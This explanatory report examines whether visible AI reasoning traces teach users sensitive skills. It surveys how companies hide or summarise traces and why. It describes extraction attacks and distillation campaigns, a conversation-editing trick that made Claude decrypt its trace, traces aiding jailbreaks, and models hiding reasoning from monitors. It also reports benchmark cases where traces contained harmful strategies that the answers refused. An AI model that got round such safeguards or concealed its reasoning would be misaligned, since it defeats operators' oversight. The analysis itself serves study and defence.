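# Do visible AI reasoning traces teach users sensitive skills?

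## What is a reasoning trace, and what would it mean to learn a skill from one?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Like a person's scratch paper, it contains attempts, checks and corrections, and often a method that would work on other problems. Companies that sell access to these models have to decide how much of the trace their customers may read. One consideration is that a reader might learn the method and later use it without the model. That would usually be welcome, but for a few methods, such as those for finding exploitable flaws in software, it could do harm. So far, the evidence on whether readers learn techniques this way is indirect.

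OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this made o1 better at breaking hard steps into simpler ones, correcting its own mistakes and changing approach when the current one was failing. This kind of training does not have to evaluate the reasoning in the trace. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct answers and proper formatting without directly considering the content of the reasoning. Such a trace was not written to teach, so anything a reader learns from it is incidental.

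When a user submits a task, the model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Earlier text shapes what comes next, so the model can use early results later in the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to its Claude models, describes traces that usually contain a restatement of the question, trial approaches, checks on intermediate results, and abandoned paths. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Many models can also use tools partway through. A model might run a search, write a few lines about the results, run a command, and write some more before it answers.

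### What a user might see

A person using such a system might see up to four things. The answer is the text meant for the user. The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model produced it. A trace summary is a shorter account shown in place of the raw trace, usually written by a second model. The tool log records searches, commands and other tool calls, with their results. Which of these the user sees varies by product.

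Even for a trivial request, a model's answer and the summary of its reasoning trace can be quite different. In a sample that OpenAI gives developers, someone asks for the capital of France. The answer is a single sentence naming Paris, but the trace summary is a whole paragraph, mostly about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm.

Reasoning traces, summaries and tool logs are sometimes mixed together. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a format that lists summaries of the model's reasoning and its tool calls in time order, so a reader sees the summaries and part of the tool log as one sequence. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the raw trace can contain tool calls, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025). Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. One of Anthropic's samples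 is a note saying that a program never renews an expired login credential and that the model is about to add the missing step. A reader learns the diagnosis from that note but not how the model reached it.

### An answer and a technique

Anthropic's guide also contains a small example that makes the central distinction clear. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder. The answer is 21. Someone who receives only that number can use it for 1071 and 462 and for nothing else. The reasoning above the answer consists of the instruction to use the Euclidean algorithm and three lines of arithmetic:

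1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The procedure is to divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder, then divide the smaller number by that remainder, and go on until nothing is left over. The last number used as a divisor is the answer. It works because any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide what remains after taking 462 away twice. Each line therefore swaps the pair for a smaller pair with the same common divisors. A reader who has grasped this can close the program and take on 1254 and 570:

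1254 = 2 × 570 + 114
570 = 5 × 114 + 0

The answer is 114, and no model had to supply it.

The three lines in Anthropic's sample are a summary of the trace, since none of the display settings returns the raw trace. A summary can therefore be enough to convey a method. The answer text can convey one too. In the same sample, the answer names the Euclidean algorithm and begins to explain the repeated division, so a reader might have learned the technique with the trace hidden. OpenAI also trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its hidden trace in the answer.

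The same distinction exists outside arithmetic. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people check claims with an AI assistant, separates a verdict from a rule. A person who hears from a model that a claim lacks support has a verdict on that claim. Learning to ask whether the people in a study are the people the claim is about would give them a rule that works on any topic.

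### Sensitive skills

Most techniques that a trace might contain are harmless. A sensitive skill is a reusable ability that has legitimate uses but could do serious harm. Finding flaws in software is one, because the engineer who repairs a flaw and the criminal who exploits it both have to find it first. Working out where a photograph was taken helps a journalist check a picture from a war, but it would also help a stalker. Identifying the author of an anonymous text and troubleshooting laboratory work that keeps failing are also sensitive skills.

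Anthropic draws a similar line for computer security. Its automatic safeguards separate activities it considers to have little or no legitimate defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use" activities, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply for access to the second category, and Anthropic now sorts these professionals into three tiers by the work they do.

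These arrangements help explain why a lasting skill might matter more than an answer. The company can stop the answers by blocking a request, lowering a customer's tier or closing the account, but the customer keeps any technique they have already learned. Someone who uses that technique without a model leaves no conversation for the company to monitor, and they can teach it to people who never had an account.

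This argument rests on how the controls work, and nobody has measured the difference it makes. It is also weaker than it first looks, because it applies best to people whose access to a model can be cut off. Anyone who can keep asking a capable model has little reason to learn the technique, and someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has no account to close.

### The five conditions

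For visible traces to spread a sensitive skill, five things have to be true together:

1. The trace contains the technique.
2. The user can follow it.
3. The user learns it.
4. The user can apply it to new cases without the model.
5. This gives the user something not as easily had otherwise.

If any of the five conditions is false for a given user and task, the worry doesn't apply in that case. The summary about the capital of France fails the first condition because it contains a fact and some thoughts about tone but no method. The common-divisor example may well meet the first four, but it fails the fifth because anyone can find Euclid's procedure in a textbook. Researchers who study dangerous uses of AI have a related measure called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet.

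Each of the five conditions can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and one can estimate the size of the risk by asking how likely each is given the ones before it. The conditions depend on one another. The people best able to follow a trace about software flaws already know a lot about the subject, so they probably have the least to gain. Beginners have more to gain but may not understand any of it. If all five conditions hold for any group, it is most likely people with intermediate knowledge.

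### Why good work with the model is no proof of learning

The third and fourth conditions concern what a person retains, which is hard to judge while the model is still helping. Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does during practice or just after it, from learning, a relatively lasting change in what that person can do. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed decades of experiments on the distinction and found that each can occur without the other.

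Recent experiments show that people can do much better at a task with an AI assistant and keep little of that gain when they work alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people finish a game of Othello with a chat assistant and another 100 finish one without it. In Othello, two players compete to cover a 64-square board with their discs. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move, so its advice was sound. Players with the assistant finished with 27.26 discs on average, compared with 21.52 for those without it. Everyone then played two similar endgames alone, and the advantage shrank to a quarter of a disc, too little to distinguish from chance. Players who more often asked outright for the next move tended to score higher with the assistant and lower without it.

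*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem et al., 2026) found a similar illusion in logic puzzles. Its 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order, and some could give up points to have a simulated assistant reveal the place of one object. The speed and accuracy of those who took this help led the researchers' statistical model to overestimate how well they would do alone. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 0.89 out of 1 on a programming task, and those who didn't scored 0.69. On a quiz 48 hours later, the AI group scored 0.39 and the others 0.52. That gap was already there at the end of the first session, so the AI group had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

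These studies tested help from an assistant and did not compare people who read a reasoning trace with people who did not. They are a warning about how to measure learning, but they do not show whether people learn from reading traces.

Performance can also understate learning. Soderstrom and Bjork give the example of a newcomer to a city who gradually learns the route to work by taking the bus every day, though nobody would know until they have to drive. In a classic 1930 experiment they describe, rats wandered a maze for ten days without any reward and seemed to have learned little. Once food appeared, their errors quickly fell to about the level of rats that had received food all along. The worry about traces similarly depends on people learning more from only watching the work than anyone can see at the time.

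Learning therefore needs to be tested later and without the model. Such a test can measure retention, which is what a person can still do without help after a delay, and transfer, which is the use of a learned method on a new problem. A test straight after practice partly measures temporary effects. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which covers the teaching of physical skills in medicine, describes the usual remedy of waiting some hours or days for those effects to fade. *Verification Learning Theory* sets a stricter standard for the skill of judging claims. The person must judge new claims on topics they have not practised, months later and without the assistant. One kind of test also cannot replace another, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) calls for separate comparisons of immediate correction, transfer to new claims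 and change over time.

Transfer is near if the new problem resembles the old one and far if it does not. Going from 1071 and 462 to 1254 and 570 is near transfer. Far transfer would be finding the largest square tiles that exactly cover a floor of 1254 by 570 centimetres. The answer is again 114, but the question doesn't mention divisors. People often miss such connections. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes an experiment in which college students memorised a story about a general who splits his army into small groups that converge on a fortress by different roads. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but few students found it. When the experimenters told students to use the story, more than 90 percent solved the problem.

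So the students remembered the technique but did not see where to apply it. In the common-divisor example, the model has already made that connection. Its summary opens by naming the Euclidean algorithm, without explaining how one would know to choose it. After a century of research, researchers still disagree about how often people manage far transfer, and *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes part of the confusion to loose comparisons. It lists nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the original and rejects any single figure for the size of the effect.

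To test directly whether traces teach, experimenters would pick a harmless technique that no participant knew, then show one group a model's answers alone and another group the answers with traces. Days or weeks later, both groups would try new problems without the model. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

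## What do AI companies show users, and why?

Without such an experiment, companies have decided what to show on other grounds. OpenAI hid the raw traces of its reasoning models from the start. Anthropic and Google both showed raw traces for part of 2025 and then replaced them with summaries. DeepSeek shows its traces and lets customers train other models on them.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek make opposite choices

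When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it gave users a summary of each trace and briefly explained why they couldn't see the trace itself. Its main argument was about monitoring, which means reading a model's traces or actions to detect misbehaviour. A trace might one day reveal that a model was manipulating its user. OpenAI argued that this only works if the model can write freely, so the company can't train the trace to follow its content policies or to please users. Without that training, a trace may contain material that OpenAI doesn't want users to see, so the company hid it. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

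OpenAI said this argument holds only if the trace is legible and faithfully reports what produced the answer. Even then, monitoring alone doesn't require hiding the trace, because a company can monitor a trace that users also read. OpenAI hides it because it doesn't want to publish text that the model hasn't been trained to make presentable.

OpenAI didn't say what it meant by competitive advantage. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) interprets the phrase to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train their models on reasoning it had invested in. Training one model, the student, on the outputs or traces of another is called distillation. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI also enforced its decision by threatening to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full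 trace.

DeepSeek, by contrast, showed users its models' reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed* noted at the time that the preview model, R1-lite-preview, displayed its reasoning steps. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released the finished R1 as an open-weight model under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, and changed its terms so that customers could train other models on R1's outputs (DeepSeek, 2025). In a guide, it told developers that they could "view, display, and distill" the trace. The company presented these decisions as openness towards other developers and gave no separate reason for letting people read traces. Hiding traces on its own website would have protected little, since anyone with enough hardware could run R1 and read everything it wrote.

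Within three weeks, in early February 2025, OpenAI began giving users of its o3-mini model a longer and more detailed summary, though still not the raw trace. A company representative told Jackson that the raw text remained hidden because it was hard to understand. For the new summaries, a processing step simplified the explanation, translated it into the user's language and removed any reasoning that OpenAI considered unsafe. Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, gave a more commercial reason on Reddit, writing that showing the whole trace "leads to competitive distillation". Weil added that at least some heavy users wanted it and that OpenAI would look for a balance.

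### Anthropic and Google show their traces, then stop

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, with its raw trace visible. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists three benefits: the trace made answers easier for people to check, let researchers look for contradictions between the trace and the answer, and was often fascinating to read. Anthropic researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics had noticed that the model reasoned much as they did, trying many angles and checking results two or three times.

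Anthropic also described drawbacks in the same announcement. It hadn't given the trace the training that shapes Claude's usual manner, so the text could seem detached, and it contained wrong turns and half-formed ideas. The company didn't know whether the trace reflected how the model reached its decisions. Visible traces might also help people jailbreak Claude, or get it to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models.

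Anthropic still hid some passages in Claude 3.7. If a trace contained potentially harmful content, on subjects such as child safety, cyber attacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic encrypted that part and showed a notice that the rest was unavailable. The model could still use the hidden passage to produce its answer. Anthropic pointed out that such content might matter for a harmless answer, so it hid the content instead of stopping the model from writing it. It intended to do this rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high.

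Encrypting these passages was the closest any of the companies came to treating the trace as dangerous to read. Under the policy, an answer can be safe to publish even if the reasoning behind it isn't. But Anthropic selected the passages by subject and potential harm, and it didn't say whether they contained reusable methods or only facts.

Anthropic switched from raw traces to summaries with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. It explained the change in one sentence of its documentation from that year, writing that summaries keep the full benefit of the reasoning "while preventing misuse". Claude 3.7 still returned its raw trace, and customers who needed a Claude 4 model's raw trace could, in rare cases, ask Anthropic's sales team for it.

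Google made a similar change that month. At its I/O conference in May 2025, it replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries in AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models. It also added summaries to the application programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to a model, having removed the raw traces there some months before. Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, mentioned the addition of summaries but not the removal of raw traces from AI Studio. The company presented summaries as a gain in transparency and hoped that a clearer format would make its models easier to understand and debug.

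Many developers disagreed. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan called the change "a fundamental downgrade" and asked for an explanation. Others replied that they had used the raw traces to see where a model had misread their instructions, and one had cancelled a subscription. Google staff conceded in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for this work and promised early notice of future changes.

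Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest reply. Kilpatrick wrote in *Massive Regression* that very few Gemini app users read the traces, so summaries made a better product there. That explains the summaries in the app but not in AI Studio, whose users are developers. Kilpatrick accepted that raw traces had clear value for developers and said that Google could explore bringing them back. Kilpatrick could also imagine raw traces becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models take on more complicated work.

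One participant in Ji_LingXuan's thread suspected the real reason was to stop competitors from distilling Gemini, and VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* also described hidden traces as protection against rivals. Neither had evidence from inside Google. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, gave VentureBeat a self-described cynical explanation for OpenAI's earlier decision to hide its raw traces: people would have noticed how incoherent they were.

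### What users get in late 2026

Anthropic's current models show less of their reasoning by default than Claude 4 did. Developers can choose a summary or no text, and no text is the default on 14 models, including every model from Claude 5 onwards. Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting the summary is that the answer starts to appear sooner. If a developer requests a summary, a different model writes it, and the original model never receives it. Anthropic also warns that on six recent models, asking Claude to put its reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction".

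Developers receive the full trace in encrypted form. They can't read it, but they send it back with the next message so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a weakness in this arrangement. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print a trace by editing the part of the conversation that came before it. The API now checks whether that part has changed. If it has, the developer gets an error or can choose to have the trace removed from the request. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models.

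OpenAI does much the same. According to its developer guide, OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning but offers a summary on request. A company reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* adds that an organisation must verify its identity before it can get summaries. OpenAI has also closed some of the gaps through which traces leaked. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the API now drops a hidden trace if someone edits an earlier message. It also scans the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, in case the model has copied its reasoning into them.

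Google likewise provides reasoning summaries for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 series only when a developer switches them on. By default, therefore, these models and the newest Claude models return answers with no account of the reasoning. Developers who switch summaries on decide whether their own customers see them.

DeepSeek still returns the trace by default. *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide to its V4 models, includes an example in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes in its trace that it needs tomorrow's date before it can look up a forecast, then calls one tool for the date and another for the weather. The answer gives only the forecast, but the trace and the tool log show the order of the steps. This method is trivial, but DeepSeek also returns traces for harder tasks.

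With other open-weight models, whoever runs the model decides whether users see its reasoning. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, part of a program for running such models, uses the markers that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 place around their reasoning to separate it from the answer. The operator can then show or discard the reasoning. OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw trace unless a customer opts out, but OpenAI's own hosted models don't offer the raw trace "for the time being".

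### Paying for text that users can't read

Companies charge for the tokens in a trace whether or not the customer sees them. Willison complained about this on the day o1 came out. OpenAI was advising developers to allow about 25,000 tokens of hidden reasoning for suitable requests, and it billed those tokens as ordinary output. Willison also felt that hiding key details of how a model had handled a complicated request was a big step backwards for developers.

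In 2025 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, so a 20,000-token trace cost $1.50, however short the summary was. Anthropic didn't charge for writing the summary. Its newer default of returning no reasoning text doesn't save customers money either, since the model still generates the whole trace. Google also charges for the full trace.

Some developers worry that they can't check their bills. One contributor to Ji_LingXuan's thread argued that hiding the text ended all accountability, because customers could no longer verify how many tokens they had paid for. Google reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, but customers who see only a summary have to trust that number.

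By November 2026 the complaint had become partly about safety. "Users pay for those tokens," O'Shei wrote, and users need to see them to follow what an AI agent is doing over a long task. O'Shei worried that if the tokens are hidden, an agent that has stopped following instructions may run for longer before anyone notices. O'Shei was arguing from experience as a developer and didn't measure how often a visible trace had prevented damage.

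### The reasons companies give

Companies have given some of the same reasons for showing traces as for hiding them. OpenAI hid o1's trace partly so that it could monitor the model, while Anthropic published Claude 3.7's partly so that outside researchers could study the model's behaviour. Anthropic also raised what it called a much more speculative concern, that showing traces could conflict with monitoring because models that learn during training that people will read their reasoning might come to hide some of it.

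Companies have also cited user experience both for showing reasoning and for hiding it. Anthropic argued in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report published with the model, that people generally trust an answer more when they can see the reasoning. It hoped that visible reasoning would help them judge answers better and write better requests. OpenAI said it hid raw traces partly because they are hard to read, and Google said few people tried to read them. These positions are compatible if developers and casual users want different things, as Kilpatrick's reply suggests, but they don't explain why a company wouldn't offer the raw trace as an option for those who want it.

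Distillation does explain that, because a rival needs only one account with access to the raw text. It is also now the reason companies explain in most detail. In 2024 and early 2025 OpenAI described distillation as a matter of competition, but companies now present it as a safety problem too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes traces as a prime target for people who want to copy a model. The group worries that a copy may reproduce the original's abilities without its safety measures. Anthropic makes the same argument about its encrypted traces and mentions cyberattacks and weapons development as misuses that a copied model might not refuse.

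The companies also report actual attempts to extract their models' reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts and later trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. In September 2026, OpenAI described a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with activity going back to early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the people behind it manipulated exchanges with the models rather than breaking any encryption.

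OpenAI followed this in November with a longer statement, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which has a section on why exact traces need protection for cybersecurity reasons. According to O'Shei's summary, OpenAI is worried that abilities in areas such as offensive security will pass from one model to another, and it found that student models did better when trained on exact traces than on summaries. The safety argument is plausible, but the companies' commercial interests support the same policy, so their statements can't show which matters more to them.

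### Has any company named learning by users?

OpenAI's concern about offensive security is similar to the worry that traces teach users sensitive skills, except that the learner is a model. None of the explanations described here includes the possibility that a person might read a trace, remember the technique and use it later without the model, although a few passages could be misread that way.

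In the system card for Claude 3.7, Anthropic wrote that showing the trace "increases the information provided to a user per query" and that this carries risks. Both risks it went on to describe concern attacks on the model's safeguards, although the quoted words alone could easily refer to people learning dangerous techniques. Anthropic said that, anecdotally, seeing the reasoning may help users understand how to jailbreak the model, and that the extra information may reduce the computing power attackers need to get around the safeguards.

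In a sense, then, Anthropic did worry that people would learn one technique, jailbreaking, from traces. Someone who learns from a trace why Claude refused a request, and what would have changed the outcome, can reuse that knowledge. Jailbreaking can't meet the fourth condition, use without the model, because it needs a model to work on. But it could still give someone access to harmful answers.

The phrase "preventing misuse" is harder to interpret because Anthropic's current guide doesn't define it. The phrase also appeared in the company's 2025 documentation for Claude 4. Anthropic's other statements suggest at least three meanings: distillation, jailbreaking and the exposure of harmful content. The phrase is broad enough to cover users learning sensitive skills, but Anthropic hasn't said that it does. Its 2025 offer of raw traces through the sales team doesn't clarify the meaning, because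 a company might want to vet customers for any of these reasons.

OpenAI's account of the 2026 extraction campaign is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that extracting hidden reasoning "can reveal information withheld from the final answer". A person could read and use such information, so this bears on the first condition, that the trace contains the technique. OpenAI then turned to the danger that others would reproduce the model's abilities and didn't discuss what a human reader might retain.

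Companies may have privately considered the possibility that reasoning traces teach users sensitive skills, but their choices suggest that it wasn't their main concern. OpenAI trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers, and Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. A company that mainly feared readers learning a method would have good reason to leave those ideas out. Both companies instead withhold the exact text, which fits better with a concern about distillation.

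Some users, however, have said they learned from traces. One contributor to Ji_LingXuan's thread listed self-education among the uses of Gemini's raw traces, and another reported understanding their own codebase better after reading the traces as they appeared. Both were asking Google to bring the traces back, and nobody tested what either could do later without the model. Understanding one's own codebase is also different from learning a technique that works on someone else's. Still, these users valued the traces for something they hadn't found in the summaries.

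## What does a trace contain that the answer leaves out?

An invented example shows what someone might learn from reading a trace. An online shop takes orders around the clock, but its weekly sales report shows nothing for Sunday. The owner gives a model access to the report program and the sales database and asks it to find the fault. The model answers in two sentences that the report's date filter ends too early and that moving its upper limit to the start of Monday will fix it. That is enough to repair this report, but it wouldn't help the owner much with the next fault.

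The trace behind that answer might go like this. The model first reasons that either the database never recorded Sunday's sales or the report leaves them out. Counting the sales in the database is a quick way to find out which, so the model does that before reading any code. It finds 212 sales for Sunday, so the fault is in the report. The model next considers a time-zone error, but that would shift sales by a few hours and move some into neighbouring days, and Saturday's total is exactly right. It then opens the date filter, which accepts sales up to "Sunday", which in the code means midnight at the start of Sunday. If this is the cause, a test sale stamped 00:00 should still appear in the report and one stamped 00:01 should not. The model tries both on a copy of the database, gets that result, and only then changes the filter.

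Almost every step in the trace would work on other faults. The model checked whether data was missing or merely not displayed. It started with the check that took the least effort and ruled out the most. Before accepting an explanation, it worked out what other effects that explanation would have and looked for them. Its choice of tool is also instructive, since one database query saved it from reading the whole program. The answer contains none of this. It has no reason to mention time zones, although the way the model ruled them out is probably the most useful part of the trace for someone who fixes software.

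Real traces are less tidy. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun et al., 2026) reports that the middle of a trace often contains repeated checks, backtracking and needless elaboration. A reader looking for the time-zone argument might have to find it among several paragraphs that don't contribute to the answer.

### Locating photographs

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model could crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasoned. Working out where a photograph was taken is a sensitive skill, and within days users were posting demonstrations of o3 doing this with ordinary photographs, some of them with no obvious landmark. The answer is a place name, perhaps with a few sentences of justification. The trace summary could also show which details the model had enlarged, which places it had considered, and why it had preferred one to another.

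A viewer might well learn something general from this, such as how much information an unremarkable photograph reveals. It is less clear that they could then do the same thing alone, because the model gets from a detail to a region by drawing on what it has learned about how a great many places look. The summary may include the detail and the conclusion, but it can't include all the knowledge that connects them. A viewer who already knows a region well could use the method there, but others would have learned where to look without learning how to interpret what they saw. The demonstrations showed what o3 could do, but nobody tested the people who watched them.

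### Why a tool log may teach more

The trace of the shop repair mixes actions with reasons. Its tool log would hold only the actions and what came of them:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count Sunday's sales in the database | 212 |
| 2 | Compare Saturday's total in the report with the database | Equal |
| 3 | Open the report's date filter | Upper limit is Sunday, 00:00 |
| 4 | Add test sales at 00:00 and 00:01 on Sunday to a copy and run the report | Only the 00:00 sale appears |
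| 5 | Change the limit to the start of Monday and run the report again | All 212 sales and both test sales appear |

Someone with a little programming experience could reconstruct most of the method from this table. Each line is something they can do themselves, in an order that worked, and each result helps explain the next action. The log also records what actually happened, whereas reasoning text may not report what produced the answer. But the log leaves out the reasons for each action. Step 2 doesn't mention time zones, so a beginner might copy the comparison with Saturday without knowing what it was for. The argument that logs teach more than reasoning text therefore applies best to readers who can work out the reasons themselves, and nobody appears to have tested it.

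Logs also matter because companies can't always hide them. To use a tool, a language model writes a request that names the tool and gives the details, known as arguments. Another program carries out the request and returns the result. If the AI company runs that program on its own servers, it can decide how much of the exchange to reveal. But many developers connect a model to their own tools, such as a code editor or a database, and their software has to read the requests to carry them out. The results come from their software, so the developers have those too.

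OpenAI's scans for leaked reasoning don't change this arrangement, because the arguments still go back to the developer's software afterwards, according to O'Shei. In the shop example, a developer who couldn't see the reasoning would still have all five rows of the table. Customers who use a finished product see only what its developer chooses to display.

The case for hiding reasoning to keep techniques from users is weaker when a technique consists mainly of actions, as in much software work, because the log may contain a large part of it.

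### Harmful traces and safe answers

A model may also work through a dangerous request in some detail before refusing it, so that the trace contains what the answer withholds.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of test material, that includes such cases. Its 1,993 prompts, in English and Chinese, come from two public collections. The first contains harmful requests in nine risk categories, with versions that use ten strategies for getting past a model's safeguards. The second is a large set of real conversations, from which the researchers took only prompts that its creators had labelled safe.

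The researchers gave these prompts to four small open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each with its tendency to refuse edited out. They discarded cases that lacked a trace or an answer, which left 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer. Three other models then labelled each part of every set safe or unsafe by majority vote. Each had to quote the passage behind its judgement. If none of the majority's quotations matched the text, human experts labelled that part again.

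Forty-six percent of the traces and 45 percent of the answers were unsafe. These totals don't show how often an unsafe trace came with a safe answer. The share could be anywhere from about 1 percent of cases, if every unsafe answer followed an unsafe trace, to 46 percent, if none did. In one of the researchers' examples, a prompt asked about getting round drug detection, and the unedited Qwen3-8B outlined detailed strategies in its trace before refusing in its answer.

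The examples are more informative than the percentages about the first condition, that the trace contains the technique. The percentages come from four models, all far smaller than the ones most people use, and two of them had lost much of their ability to refuse. The label "unsafe" also covers hate speech and other content that doesn't teach a skill. The benchmark does show that refusing in the answer doesn't guarantee a harmless trace.

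A company could remove the harmful passages from a trace before showing it, much as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7. The benchmark results suggest this is hard to automate. The researchers tested 18 guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and scored them using F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The average score was 75.75 percent on prompts, 70.53 percent on answers and 66.31 percent on traces. The best guard model for traces missed 13.65 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15.77 percent of the safe ones.

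Finding the harmful passage was even harder. Only a few of the guard models explained their judgements, and the best of these scored 14.88 percent for how closely its evidence matched the passages the labelling models had quoted. A company relying on such a tool could withhold whole traces with moderate accuracy but would struggle to remove only the harmful passage.

### What student models gain from traces

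Researchers can also measure the information in traces by training models on them. If a student model learns more from full traces than from summaries of the same work, the traces must contain something useful to it that the summaries lack.

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) compared full reasoning traces with shortened ones as training data. Two teacher models answered questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, and the researchers kept about 283,000 correct traces from each. Other models then shortened the traces to between 8.6 and 21.0 percent of their original length, with instructions to preserve the essential steps and insights. The researchers trained four student models on either the full or the shortened traces, and also trained three of them on answers alone. Full traces produced the highest overall accuracy for every combination of teacher,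 student and training method. Students trained on shortened traces reached roughly 89 to 96 percent of that accuracy.

Students trained only on answers usually did far worse, partly because some of them never learned to stop writing and their scores collapsed. The fairest comparison comes from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student that avoided this problem under a lighter training method. It answered 86.2 percent of questions correctly after training on full traces, 83.0 percent after training on the better set of shortened traces, and 78.1 percent after training on answers alone. Full traces therefore added about eight percentage points over answers alone, and the shortened traces, which were a seventh as long, added about five.

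In one set of runs, shortening the traces lowered the three larger students' scores by 4.7 to 8.5 points in medicine but only 1.4 to 4.0 in science. Griot and colleagues think this is because medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names and doses, while long derivations contain more unnecessary words.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for a sensitive skill, described in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). A teacher model in OpenAI's Astra class carried out programming and defensive security tasks. One copy of a student model trained on the summaries that users can see, and an identical copy trained on the exact traces. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning and took two cybersecurity tests. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs used in web browsers.

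| Test | Reinforcement learning | Reasoning budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | Small | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The reasoning budget is the amount of text a student may write while working, about 520,000 tokens at the largest setting and 16,000 at the small one, by a weighted count. With the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces won both tests, but with the small one it lost to the student trained on summaries. *Compress-Distill* suggests a possible reason, because its students picked up the length of their training material as well as its content. One student did better at mathematics after training on shortened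 traces, because after training on full ones it often ran out of space before reaching an answer.

The teacher's security work was defensive, which matters for sensitive skills. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded that a large enough set of exact traces of authorised work can give a student skills that apply beyond the original tasks. If so, a company can't keep a dangerous technique out of its traces just by refusing dangerous requests.

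OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it tested only one starting model. It plans to repeat the work with other students and training procedures. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), an agency report on the same announcement, describes the students with exact traces as "generally" better, which is fair because the result reversed at small budgets. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence that, after further reinforcement learning, students without the full hidden traces could improve as much as students with them.

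A student model also does not need the whole trace. Hwang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on traces for 1,000 problems and averaged its scores on three tests of mathematics and science. The average was 73.51 with full traces and rose to 75.19 when the researchers removed the middle of long traces. It fell to 70.92 when they kept a random selection of steps, and to 60.08 when another model compressed the traces. The researchers suspect that compression disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning. They also suggest that a student model can fill in a missing middle from what it learned in earlier training.

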